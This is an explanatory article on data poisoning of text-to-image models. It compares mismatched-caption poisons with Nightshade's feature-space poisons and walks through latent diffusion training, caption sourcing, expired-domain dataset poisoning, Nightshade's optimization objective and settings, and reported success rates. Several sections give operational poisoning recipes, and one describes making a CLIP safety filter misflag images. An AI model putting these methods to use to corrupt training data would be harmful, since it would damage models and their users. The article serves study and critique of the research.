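# Mismatched-Caption and Feature-Space Poisons for Text-to-Image Models

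## How text-to-image models learn from captions, and where a poison enters

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, draws a picture from a written description called a prompt. It learns to match words with what they depict from hundreds of millions of web images, each with a short caption. Data poisoning means planting examples in that collection so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoning described here corrupts the meaning of a single word, so that a prompt for a dog produces a cat.

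The word under attack, "dog" in this example, is the target concept, or C. The cat that appears in its place is the destination concept, or A. An attacker can cause this switch in two ways. A mismatched-caption poison is an ordinary picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. A feature-space poison is a picture of a dog with an accurate caption, whose pixels have been altered slightly so that the model represents it as a cat. Older papers on image classifiers use the terms "dirty-label" and "clean-label" for these two kinds of poison.

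*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) tests both mismatched-caption and feature-space poisons on the same models, so it is a natural starting point for comparing them. The University of Chicago group behind it released its tool for making feature-space poisons as an app and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. The group recommends the tool to artists and studios as a deterrent against companies that scrape their work without permission, so the "attacker" in this literature may well be an illustrator protecting her own pictures.

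### Training a latent diffusion model

Most leading image models of 2022 and 2023 used latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing power. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days. Latent diffusion models instead learn to remove noise from a compressed version of the picture.

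1. An image encoder, F, turns the picture *x* into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z* = F(*x*). (Rombach and colleagues write the encoder as a script E; F is the letter in the Nightshade study.) With a reduction factor of 8, a picture 256 pixels square becomes a 32-by-32 grid. A matching decoder turns latents back into pictures. The trainer builds this pair once, beforehand, and then leaves it alone.
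2. The trainer picks a time step *t* at random from 1 to *T*, draws random noise ε of the same shape as the latent, and mixes the two: $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule. At small *t* the mixture is nearly all picture, and at large *t* nearly all noise.
3. A text encoder, $\tau_\theta$, turns the caption *y* into a list of vectors.
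4. A second network, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the time step and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. The caption reaches it through cross-attention, a mechanism that compares each location in the picture with each piece of the caption and feeds that location a mixture weighted towards the pieces that match it best.

The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

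$$L = \mathbb{E}_{F(x),\,y,\,\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise draws and time steps; $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is the standard normal distribution from which the noise is drawn; θ denotes the adjustable weights; and the double bars with the subscript 2 denote the distance between the true and predicted noise. Rombach and colleagues trained their 1.45-billion-parameter text-to-image model on the web dataset LAION-400M, using this same loss to adjust the text encoder and the noise predictor together.

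A heavily noised latent holds few clues to the picture underneath, so the caption is the best remaining hint. Over many image-caption pairs, the network learns to associate the word "dog" with certain kinds of latent. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts and removes noise step by step, using the prompt in place of a caption, and passes the result through the decoder.

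An outsider who contributes data can influence *x* and *y* in this loss. A mismatched-caption poison uses a false *y*, such as the word "dog" with the latent of a cat, and the network learns to associate the two. A feature-space poison keeps *y* accurate and alters *x*. The noise predictor receives only F(*x*), while a person checking the dataset looks at *x*. If someone can shift F(*x*) a long way while barely changing *x*, the network will train on features that don't match what the person sees.

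### Where the captions come from, and when training happens

Software collects the captions for a dataset of this size. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes LAION-5B, a widely used collection, as a list of five billion entries, each an image address with a caption. Anyone training on it downloads the images from those addresses. The captions come from the code of the web pages, chiefly from ALT text, the description that a browser shows when an image fails to load. Whoever runs the page writes the ALT text, and ordinary visitors rarely see it.

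According to Shan and colleagues, curators typically remove only pairs whose captions have too little detail or match the image poorly, and they rely on an alignment filter, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image, to identify these pairs. Some trainers have also begun to replace web captions with text from a captioning model (recaptioning), which changes what a poisoner can control.

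Models can be trained from scratch or by continuous training. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and poison and clean data compete from the first step. It is expensive, and Shan and colleagues cite about 150,000 GPU hours, or $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Companies therefore often prefer continuous training, which updates a finished model on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained this way from a predecessor, and firms such as NovelAI and Scenario.gg update public models for their own products.

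Continuous training both hinders and helps the poisoner. The poison has to undo what the model has already learned from a very large number of dog pictures. But the new data is a small batch, so a few hundred planted pairs make up a far larger share of it than they would of the original collection.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data, choosing both the picture and the text. The attacker has no access to the training process or the deployed model, but can compute poisons on an open-source text-to-image model, which serves as a surrogate when the trainer's own model is unavailable. Earlier attacks on diffusion models required much more access, since the attacker had to alter the denoising steps or the training loss.

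In the study's first round of tests, the attacker has a clean copy of the model under attack, which is realistic for an open model such as Stable Diffusion but not for a closed one. The study also adds its poisons directly to the training set. In practice, an artist posts pictures online for scrapers to collect, and Shan and colleagues expect scrapers to miss a large portion of them.

Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set, a step the Nightshade experiments take for granted. Many URLs in published datasets point to expired domains, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can favour domains whose captions already contain a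 chosen word and could, for example, serve cat images for captions about dogs. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

Shan and colleagues argue that a few hundred poisoned pairs can matter in a collection of hundreds of millions because each concept appears in only a small share of the captions, which they call concept sparsity. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs, and found "dog" in 0.1% of them and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the concepts they counted fell below 0.04%, or 240,000 images. Including pictures whose captions use closely related words raises the shares, but more than 92% of concepts still stay under 0.2%. A poison aimed at "dog" therefore has to outweigh only the pictures that teach "dog" and closely related concepts, and the size of the rest of the collection hardly matters. The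 argument is sound but incomplete, because 0.1% of 600 million is still 600,000 dog pictures, which a few hundred cat pictures captioned "dog" would not obviously outweigh. The study's successes with small numbers of poisons come from smaller runs. One used a training set of a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. The others were updates of 100,000 pairs, in which only about 100 captions would mention a dog at the LAION-Aesthetic rate. The study did not include a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs with a few hundred poisons among them.

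### Older relatives of the two poisons

Both kinds of poison descend from attacks on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The crude attack is to give training examples the wrong label. Shan and colleagues cite work on this going back to 2011 and say that an attacker needs to poison roughly 20% of the training set to degrade a classifier's overall performance. Partly because of that figure, people assumed that models trained on billions of images were safe.

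The subtler attack is called feature collision. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues aimed to make a classifier mislabel one particular test picture. They imperceptibly changed a training picture from another class until the network's internal features for it were close to those of the test picture. The label still looked correct to a person. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates a related attack with an airplane as the test picture and several altered frogs around it in feature space. A classifier trained on those frogs moves its boundary to keep them on the frog side, which puts the airplane there too.

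Nightshade applies the same idea to image generation. In both cases, training ties a label to the features of something else, such as "frog" to an airplane or "dog" to a cat. A classifier goes from picture to label, so the damage shows as a wrong label on one picture, whereas a generator goes from label to picture, so the damage shows whenever someone types the word. Nightshade also inherits a difficulty from the classifier work. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out that feature collision is reliable when the attacker knows the victim's network, but different networks extract different features, so a collision in one may not be a collision in another.

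Mismatched-caption poisoning more closely resembles attacks on contrastive image-text models, which learn to tell which caption belongs to which image. The best known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of this type trained on 3 million or 15 million captioned web images. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker searches the dataset for captions that contain the name of the wrong class, then attaches each of them to the chosen image. Carlini and colleagues report that such attacks can work by poisoning as little as 0.001% of an uncurated dataset,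 a tiny fraction of what the classifier attacks needed.

A variant plants a backdoor, which makes the model misread any picture that carries a small visual mark, the trigger. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences, put a trigger on 1,500 of the roughly 3 million Conceptual Captions images and swapped their captions for ones naming the target class. It also tested a version that kept the original, truthful captions. This set-up is still standard, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also poisoned 1,500 pairs, this time out of 500,000, with "banana" as the wrong answer. Unlike these attacks, the Nightshade attacks need no trigger or particular picture, because an everyday word in the prompt is enough to produce the wrong image.

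### The models and the measurements in the Nightshade study

Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one, LD-CC, themselves on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, following Rombach and colleagues' method. Each LD-CC model took eight days to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The version trained without poison scored almost as well on image quality as one trained on the full 3.3 million pairs. The other three were public models that had already been trained, and they trained these further on a random sample from LAION with the poison mixed in.

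| Label | Model | Earlier training data | Clean pairs alongside the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | Latent diffusion, trained from scratch | None | 1 million |
| SD-V2 | Stable Diffusion 2, 865 million parameters | About 600 million LAION pairs | 100,000 |
| SD-XL | Stable Diffusion XL, over 2.6 billion parameters | Over 600 million pairs, internal to Stability AI | 100,000 |
| DF | DeepFloyd, with an architecture unlike the other three | About 600 million LAION pairs | 100,000 |

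The update-set size in the last column is uncertain. Shan and colleagues give it as 100,000 pairs in their main text but 50,000 in the appendix. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), presents the study again without that appendix and gives 100,000 in both text and table, so the larger number is probably correct. If the true figure was 50,000, every poison count for these three models is twice as large a share of the update as it appears.

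All four models date from 2022 and 2023. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 at the end of 2022 and DeepFloyd in 2023, and *SDXL* (2023), the paper on Stable Diffusion XL, appeared in July of that year. The study did not test closed systems such as Midjourney or DALL-E 3. Its results are evidence about open models of that generation and may not hold for the models people use in 2026.

The 121 target concepts were 91 everyday objects, such as "car" and "handbag", and 30 art styles, such as cubism and anime. To test a poisoned model, the group generated 1,000 images from different random starting points, using the prompt "a photo of" the object or "a painting in" the style. They computed the attack success rate, the share of images that fail to show C, in two ways.

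The first test used a CLIP classifier to assign each image to one of the 91 objects or one of the 30 styles, and any answer other than C counted as a successful attack. The four clean models got more than 92% right on this test, so a success rate of up to 8% is not evidence that the poison worked. In the second test, 185 people recruited on the survey platform Prolific each rated 20 images on a five-point scale for how accurately the prompt described the picture. The two lowest ratings counted as successes. Attack success rates were generally higher with the human ratings than with the classifier, so the CLIP figures are more conservative.

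Neither test checks whether the picture shows A. A garbled image counts as a success just as a perfect cat does, so "90% success" for an attack on "dog" means that 90% of the pictures were not recognisably dogs. The tests can also understate the damage. Shan and colleagues noticed that many images that still passed as C were incoherent, including a dog with six legs.

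## How the two kinds of poison are made

Making a mismatched-caption poison takes no computation, because the attacker only pairs existing pictures with existing captions. For a feature-space poison, the attacker must run an optimization on every image.

### Cat pictures under dog captions

Shan and colleagues use the mismatched-caption attack as the baseline for judging Nightshade. To make "dog" produce a cat, the attacker takes four steps:

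1. Choose a destination concept A that is unrelated to the target concept C. Here C is "dog" and A is "cat".
2. Collect captions that contain the word "dog" and do not mention cats. Two from the study are "A dog on the grass" and "Dog digital art".
3. Collect pictures that clearly show a cat and contain nothing of a dog.
4. Pair the dog captions with the cat pictures.

The exclusions in steps 2 and 3 make the poison more effective. If a caption mentioned a dog chasing a cat, the network could correctly link the cat in the picture to the word "cat", and "dog" would change less. If the picture showed a dog beside the cat, the pair would partly teach the true meaning of "dog". The "unrelated" concepts in step 1 can still be similar. Shan and colleagues describe their 121 concepts as semantically distinct, which makes dogs and cats unrelated, and one of their demonstrations turns "sport car"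 into a Tesla.

The attacker has to control both the picture and the text. She can easily do this on her own website by uploading a cat picture with a dog caption in its ALT text. Ordinary visitors would rarely notice, though Shan and colleagues say that search engines might index the page wrongly. They do not mention that screen readers, which read ALT text aloud, would give blind visitors the wrong description.

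### Swapping the picture behind a link

An attacker who cannot write captions can still create a mismatch by changing the picture. Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M. They chose ten object names, each appearing in at least 1,000 captions for images hosted on cheap expired domains. The domains for all ten would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

For the label "apple", for example, the researchers selected 1,000 captions containing that word and one unrelated picture that a model would not normally label as an apple. They replaced all 1,000 original images with that picture. They changed only their own copy of the dataset, so nobody else received the poison. Then they trained a CLIP model on the altered data and had it label the chosen pictures. It gave the attacker's label to 60% of them. The 1,000 swapped images for each label made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

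In a parallel test, Carlini and colleagues placed ten harmless pictures behind captions that the LAION index marks as unsafe, to make the safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which relies on CLIP features, flag them as pornographic. This worked for about 90% of the pictures. Because training such a model is expensive, they put all the attacks into a single run. The 60% figure therefore rests on one model and ten pictures, and the true rate could be quite different.

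The result carries over only partly to image generators. The experiment tested whether a CLIP model would match one particular picture with the wrong word. An attacker who wants a generator to draw cats for "dog" has to change what the word means to the model in general, and would probably need to pair many different cat pictures with dog captions. Carlini and colleagues did not try this, but they showed that someone with no control over the captions can create enough mismatches in a web-scale list to change a model trained on it.

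An attacker who swaps captions instead of posting new pairs can choose among existing captions but cannot improve them, and a caption may mention a dog only in passing. Swapping has the small advantage that it removes a truthful pair from the training data as well as adding a false one.

### Making every pair pull the same way

Mismatched pairs are easy to make but individually weak. Stable Diffusion XL needed about a thousand of them before prompts for dogs clearly produced cats. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to make each pair more effective. For each training example, the gradient is the direction in which the trainer should adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on that example. Web pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and caption wording, so their gradients also differ and partly cancel when the trainer combines them. Shan and colleagues argue that a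 small set of poisons whose gradients all point in the same direction can outweigh a much larger set of clean examples.

They make both halves of the pair more consistent. They keep only captions that centre on the dog. For the cats, they use a text-to-image model to generate "anchor images" from the prompt "a photo of cat", because these pictures show typical cats as the model represents them.

An attacker could stop there and pair the generated cats with the selected dog captions, making a mismatched-caption poison with better images and captions. Shan and colleagues go further because a trainer could spot the mismatch by eye or with an alignment filter. In their last step, they replace each generated cat with a real photograph of a dog, altered so that its features match those of the cat. This step is intended to hide the poison while keeping its effect. The study compares finished Nightshade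 poisons with ordinary mismatched pairs, but not with pairs of generated cats and selected dog captions, so it does not separate the effect of the better images and captions from that of the altered photographs.

They also tried Glaze, an existing tool that the same group built to stop models from imitating individual artists. Glaze shifts the features of an artwork towards those of a copy in another style. Shan explains in the dissertation that a style-transfer model makes the copy, for example by redrawing the artwork as an oil painting by Van Gogh. Both versions show the same subject, so the alteration affects almost only style. Poisoning with Glaze took about as many samples as poisoning with mismatched pairs. One plausible reason is that each artwork has its own redrawn copy as a target, so the altered images are not all shifted towards one typical example of A.

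### Nightshade's three steps

The attacker starts with a large collection of natural picture-caption pairs about dogs, an open text-to-image model, M, and a limit on how much the pictures can visibly change. Shan and colleagues' procedure uses these to produce as many poisons as the attacker wants.

1. **Choose captions that centre on "dog".** The text encoder of M turns the word "dog" and each caption into vectors. The attacker ranks the captions by cosine similarity to "dog", a score that reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A caption such as "a photo of a dog" should rank above a long one that mentions a dog in passing. The attacker keeps the 5,000 highest-ranked captions and draws the required number from them at random, so that a defender cannot simply repeat the procedure and recover the same set.
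2. **Generate the anchor images.** The attacker prompts M with "a photo of cat" once for each planned poison. For an art style the prompt is "a painting in style of" followed by the name of the style.
3. **Alter the dog photographs.** Each chosen caption already has its own natural photograph of a dog. The attacker picks an anchor cat and changes the photograph slightly until its features come close to those of the anchor. The caption and the altered photograph then go into the poison set, and the attacker discards the anchor, so every poison copies a different generated cat.

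It is unclear from the published numbers how selective step 1 was. Shan and colleagues give 5,000 as both the number of top-ranked captions and the size of the whole natural collection, which would mean the ranking excluded nothing. Their appendix contrasts the normal procedure, which requires an exact match with the word C, with a variant that ranks every caption in LAION-5B, with or without that word. Most likely, the normal procedure also ranked more than 5,000 captions. The variant brings in captions about closely related things and spreads more of the damage to neighbouring concepts.

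In the experiments, the natural pairs came from the part of LAION-5B outside LAION-Aesthetic. LAION-Aesthetic had supplied most of the earlier training data, so the models had probably not seen these photographs. For each target concept, the group chose A at random from the other concepts in the same category, so objects were paired with other objects and styles with other styles.

This method requires control of only the picture. The caption stays true, so the attacker, a website editor or the original photographer can write it. An illustrator, for example, can apply the third step to her own drawing of a dog and caption it accurately.

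### The objective

The third step is an optimization problem. Shan and colleagues look for the change in the pixels that minimizes the following quantity:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2\;+\;\lambda\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the natural photograph of a dog. Shan and colleagues add the subscript *t* for its caption, but *t* already stands for the time step in the training loss.
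- δ is the change to the photograph's pixels, and is the only quantity the attacker adjusts. The finished poison image is *x* + δ.
- *F* is the image encoder of the attacker's model, and *xᵃ* is the anchor image of a cat.
- The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of features. It falls to zero if the altered dog has exactly the same features as the cat.
- ‖δ‖ with the subscript LPIPS measures how different the altered photograph looks from the original. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the responses of a trained vision network to the two pictures, which tracks human judgement better than counting changed pixels.
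- *p* is the perturbation budget, the amount of visible change that costs nothing.
- λ sets how heavily any change beyond the budget counts. Shan and colleagues write it as α, which would clash with the α in the noise schedule.

The attacker starts with the unaltered photograph and changes it in small, repeated steps. In each step, a program runs the picture through F, computes the objective, works backwards through F to find how each pixel affects the objective, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. Working backwards requires the weights of F, so the attacker needs an open model.

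Shan and colleagues cropped all images to 512 by 512 pixels, set the budget *p* to 0.07 and ran 500 cycles with Adam, a standard optimization method. Each image took 94 seconds on average on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, so 100 poisons would take a little over two and a half hours. They would take longer without a graphics card. Shan reports that Glaze, which also runs 500 cycles through Stable Diffusion's encoder, takes an average of 1.2 minutes per artwork on the same type of card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel i7 processor.

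An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a latent has only three numbers, and the dog photograph's latent is (2, 0, 1) and the anchor cat's is (0, 2, 1). Let *p* be 0.07 and λ be 100.

| Candidate image | Latent | Feature distance, squared | LPIPS | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered dog | (2, 0, 1) | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Slightly altered dog | (0.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.5 |
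| Heavily altered dog | (0.1, 1.9, 1) | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02 | 0.12 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 5.02 |

The heavily altered dog has almost the same latent as the cat, but its visible change exceeds the budget by 0.05, and the penalty makes it a worse choice than the slightly altered dog. If λ were 5 instead of 100, the penalty would be 0.25 and the total 0.27, so the optimization would select the heavily altered dog. The budget is therefore a soft limit whose strictness depends on λ, and Shan and colleagues do not list the value of λ in their settings.

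### What the encoder F is

Shan and colleagues call F the model's image feature extractor but do not name a specific network. In a latent diffusion model, F is almost certainly the encoder of the variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder. Their background section describes latent diffusion in these terms, and they say in discussing defences that the image extractors of text-to-image models learn by reconstructing the original image. Shan comes closest to saying this directly in the dissertation, which describes the extractor and decoder as often being a variational autoencoder pair.

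The training procedure supports the same answer. The noise predictor receives only the latent, so an alteration that left the latent unchanged would have no effect on training. The main alternative would be a CLIP-type image encoder, but Shan and colleagues found that their alterations had little effect on the features that CLIP-type alignment filters use.

The dissertation describes Stable Diffusion's feature extractor as a ViT (vision transformer) with 83 million parameters. "ViT" is probably a mistake, because that number is about right for Stable Diffusion's whole autoencoder, which consists mostly of convolutional layers.

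Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a 512-by-512 colour picture from 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, to 16,384, arranged in a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Many different pictures must therefore have nearly the same latent, and the attacker searches among them for one that still looks like the original dog.

The search is hard, however, because the decoder has to rebuild the picture from the latent. A face-recognition network needs to keep only what distinguishes one person from another, and a small change to the pixels can shift its features a long way. Shan explains that a text-to-image encoder keeps much more of the picture, including its objects, colours and layout, so the same shift requires a more visible change. Fawkes and LowKey, which alter photographs to defeat face recognition, performed poorly against image generators even when their alterations were highly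 visible.

### Why the training loss treats both poisons alike

Take one dog caption *y* and one anchor cat *xᵃ*. A mismatched-caption poison gives the network the latent F(*xᵃ*). A feature-space poison gives it the latent of an altered dog photograph, which differs from the cat's by a remainder *r*:

$$F(x+\delta)=F(x^a)+r$$

After the trainer adds noise ε at time step *t*, the noise predictor receives one of these two inputs:

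$$\text{mismatched caption:}\quad z_t=\alpha_t F(x^a)+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

$$\text{feature space:}\quad z_t=\alpha_t F(x^a)+\alpha_t r+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

The caption, the time step and the noise the network has to predict are the same in both cases. If *r* is small, the two training examples are nearly identical, and if *r* is zero, they are exactly identical, although one started as a picture of a cat and the other as a picture of a dog. The loss contains no term for how the original picture looks to a person.

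It may seem odd that predicting noise can teach a network what a dog looks like. Since the noisy latent is a known mixture of latent and noise, any prediction of the noise implies a guess ẑ about the clean latent *z*. Substituting that guess into the loss gives

$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert_2^2=\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2$$

The network therefore reduces its loss by predicting the latent that goes with the caption. Shan's dissertation gives a simpler account, in which a generator produces features from a caption and the trainer adjusts it until its output matches the features of the picture. In either account, both poisons train the network to produce the features of a cat when the caption describes a dog.

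When noise hides almost everything in the latent, the guess that minimizes squared error is the average of the latents that occur with similar captions. Each poison moves the average for "dog" towards a cat. If the average moves far enough, a user who types "a photo of a dog" gets a cat.

Averaging alone does not explain how a few poisons can overcome many clean examples, because a small minority of cat latents would shift the average for "dog" only slightly. Shan and colleagues therefore rely on the further claim that consistent poison gradients affect the model more than scattered clean ones. The equations show that the two kinds of poison should act alike, but the claim about their strength depends on experiments.

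The older terms "clean-label" and "dirty-label" describe only how a poison looks to a person checking the dataset, because a feature-space poison is also mislabelled for training purposes.

### Where the likeness breaks down

The argument depends on the size of *r*, but Shan and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeds, not how close the features came to those of the anchors. There is reason to doubt that *r* is very small. The autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so if an altered photograph that still looks like a dog had exactly the latent of a cat, the decoder would output a cat, a serious failure on an almost ordinary photograph. Such failures may be possible, but their account of why these features are hard to shift suggests that a strict limit on visible changes will often leave the latent somewhere between the dog's and the cat's.

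The direction of *r* also matters. If the remainders varied at random across poisons, they would tend to cancel during training, and the average effect would still point towards a cat. But every optimization starts from a photograph of a dog, so an incomplete one probably leaves some of the dog's features each time. These remainders would add up instead of cancelling, and would weaken the poison or teach the network a blend of the two animals.

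A partial shift might still do harm. In discussing Glaze, Shan points out that generators interpolate between the features they have learned, so a small shift can produce an incoherent mixture of two styles. A similar mixture of dog and cat could count as a success in the Nightshade tests. Shan and colleagues also show example images with a stronger effect, although these were selected. After 100 or more poisons, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for the poisoned words depict the destination concept.

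The likeness also depends on the trainer using an encoder similar to the attacker's, a limitation shared by feature-collision attacks on classifiers. Any reasonable encoder will give a real picture of a cat the features of a cat, but an encoder other than the attacker's may represent the altered photograph mostly as a dog. Models that work directly on pixels, such as DeepFloyd, one of the four in the study, have no such latent, and the equations above do not explain why a feature-space poison should work on them.

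Resizing could also weaken the match. Shan and colleagues computed the poisons at 512 by 512 pixels, which they give as the models' input size. A trainer who crops or rescales the photographs differently would pass different pixels to F, and the alteration might then have less effect. A mismatched pair would still work after the same changes, since a cat is still recognizable in a smaller picture.

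### What cross-attention maps add

Cross-attention provides some evidence of the poison's effect inside the network. Researchers can display the cross-attention weights for any word in a prompt as a map that is brighter where the word has more influence. In a clean model, the map for "hat" should be bright in the shape of a hat.

Shan and colleagues compared such maps in Stable Diffusion 2 before and after poisoning it with 200 Nightshade samples. They show two target concepts, "hat", which was poisoned toward banana, and "handbag", which was poisoned toward fork. The clean model's maps clearly outline the hat and the handbag. In the poisoned model, the bright area for "hat" is shaped like a banana, and the one for "handbag" like a fork. This is expected if the poison attached the destination's features to the target word, and hard to explain if it only made the pictures worse.

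The evidence is limited to two illustrated cases, with no measurement across the other concepts. The maps also partly repeat what the finished pictures show. If a model draws a banana when the prompt names only a hat, the word "hat" will probably influence the image most where the banana is, whatever caused the change. Both cases involve objects, which occupy a definite part of the picture. Shan and colleagues note that a style usually fills the whole image, so a map for "cubism" would have no outline to move.

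A more direct test of the argument from the loss would compare a model poisoned with Nightshade samples to one poisoned with mismatched pairs for the same words. If the two poisons are nearly the same training example, the two models' maps should change in the same way. Shan and colleagues published maps only for the Nightshade case.

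## How many poisons each kind needs

In tests, Nightshade needed roughly 100 to 200 samples to corrupt a word, while mismatched pairs needed 750 to 1,000. This gap would be unexpected if the two kinds of poison gave the network nearly the same training example. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), who introduced Nightshade in *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attribute the gap to how they choose captions and images, but they did not test that explanation separately.

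### The counts side by side

The last column of this table shows the number of poisons divided by the number of clean pairs in the run, which is a million for LD-CC and 100,000 for the three pretrained models. The shares for the pretrained models double if their updates used only 50,000 pairs.

| Poison | Model | Samples | Success rate | Poisons as a share of clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs | LD-CC | 500 | 77% by CLIP, 82% by human raters | 0.05% |
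| Mismatched pairs | LD-CC | 1,000 | 92% by CLIP, 98% by human raters | 0.1% |
| Mismatched pairs | SD-V2, SD-XL, DF | 750 | 85% by both measures | 0.75% |
| Mismatched pairs | SD-V2, SD-XL, DF | 1,000 | Over 90% | 1% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70–80% | 0.005% on LD-CC, 0.05% on the rest |
| Nightshade | SD-XL | 100 | 85% by CLIP | 0.1% |
| Nightshade | All four | 200 | Over 84% | 0.02% on LD-CC, 0.2% on the rest |
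| Nightshade | SD-XL | 300 | 97% by CLIP | 0.3% |

All these shares are far below the 20% that classifier attacks were thought to need. Shan and colleagues also cite an earlier attack that planted a hidden trigger in diffusion models and had to poison half the dataset.

The Nightshade figures come from tests where the attacker had a clean copy of the target model. With 200 poison samples, the CLIP success rate was 96% on LD-CC, 91% on SD-XL, 90% on DeepFloyd and 87% on SD-V2. Another table in the paper gives 96% for SD-XL, also at 200 samples. Shan and colleagues do not explain the five-point difference, and the tables have no error bars, so a gap of a few points between two entries probably means little.

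The paper's abstract claims that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" what SD-XL draws for a prompt. The 85% figure at 100 samples falls short of that, since about one picture in seven still passed as the target concept. Shan and colleagues also asked raters whether the images that the classifier had accepted were usable, and the raters found 40% of them usable after 25 poisons and 20% after 50. If 50 poisons leave 20% to 30% of the pictures passing as dogs, and a fifth of those are usable, someone who asks for a dog gets a usable one about 5% of the time. The paper has no matching usability ratings for mismatched pairs, so the two kinds of poison can't be compared on this measure.

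### How large the saving is

The paper reports both that Nightshade cuts the number of samples by "an order of magnitude" and that it needs less than 20% as many as the simple attack. The ratio depends on which success rates one compares.

| Success rate compared | Mismatched pairs | Nightshade samples | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80%, LD-CC | 500 | 50 | 10 times |
| About 85%, pretrained models, using the SD-XL result | 750 | 100 | 7.5 times |
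| About 85%, pretrained models, using the figure for all four | 750 | 200 | 3.75 times |
| Over 90%, LD-CC or SD-XL | 1,000 | 200 | 5 times |

Nightshade therefore needs about four to ten times fewer poison samples than the simple attack. The tenfold reduction holds at the low end of attack success, where a quarter of the images still show the right thing. Comparing Nightshade's 100 samples with the simple attack's 1,000 also gives a factor of ten, but Nightshade's success rate there is 85%, while the simple attack's is above 90%.

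These ratios are approximate and could be too low or too high. All four models exceeded the "over 84%" success rate, so the 3.75-fold reduction in poisons understates Nightshade's performance on the easier models. The published success rates are also for widely spaced poison counts. Mismatched pairs might have reached 90% at 850 poisons, or Nightshade at 150, and either would change the ratio. Shan's dissertation charts the two attacks together, but only up to 300 poisons, well before mismatched pairs succeed.

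### What the saving costs in computing time

At 94 seconds an image, generating 50 Nightshade poisons takes 78 minutes and generating 200 takes a little over five hours. Mismatched pairs take no computation, so an attacker with a thousand cat pictures and a place to post them could finish a mismatched-caption attack sooner.

Needing fewer poisons matters more when only some of the images an attacker posts reach the training set. Suppose that scrapers collect one in ten. She has to post 1,000 Nightshade images, which take 26 hours to compute, to get 100 into the training set. To get 1,000 mismatched pairs in, she has to post 10,000 cat pictures with dog captions. Shan and colleagues say they want stronger poisons because the attacker does not know which sites a trainer will scrape, or when.

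An illustrator who used mismatched pairs to protect her drawings would have to publish pictures unrelated to her work, so a feature-space poison would be worth the 94 seconds it takes per drawing even if it were no stronger.

### Why a small, uniform set might win

Nightshade's design relies on poison gradients that point in similar directions, while the clean gradients partly cancel each other out. In an earlier version of the paper, Shan and colleagues write that the poison gradients should also be large and point away from the clean ones.

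The attacker cannot compute these gradients, because she has neither the clean data nor access to training, so she uses focused captions and generated cats instead. A caption that clearly names a dog should change only the weights connected with "dog", and a picture that clearly shows something unrelated should move those weights in one distinct direction.

Some simple algebra, which is not from the paper, gives an idea of how much agreement could matter. Take *n* examples whose gradients all have length *g*, and let *c* be the average cosine similarity between two of them, so that *c* is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The length of their sum is

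$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \Bigr\rVert = g\,\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\,c}$$

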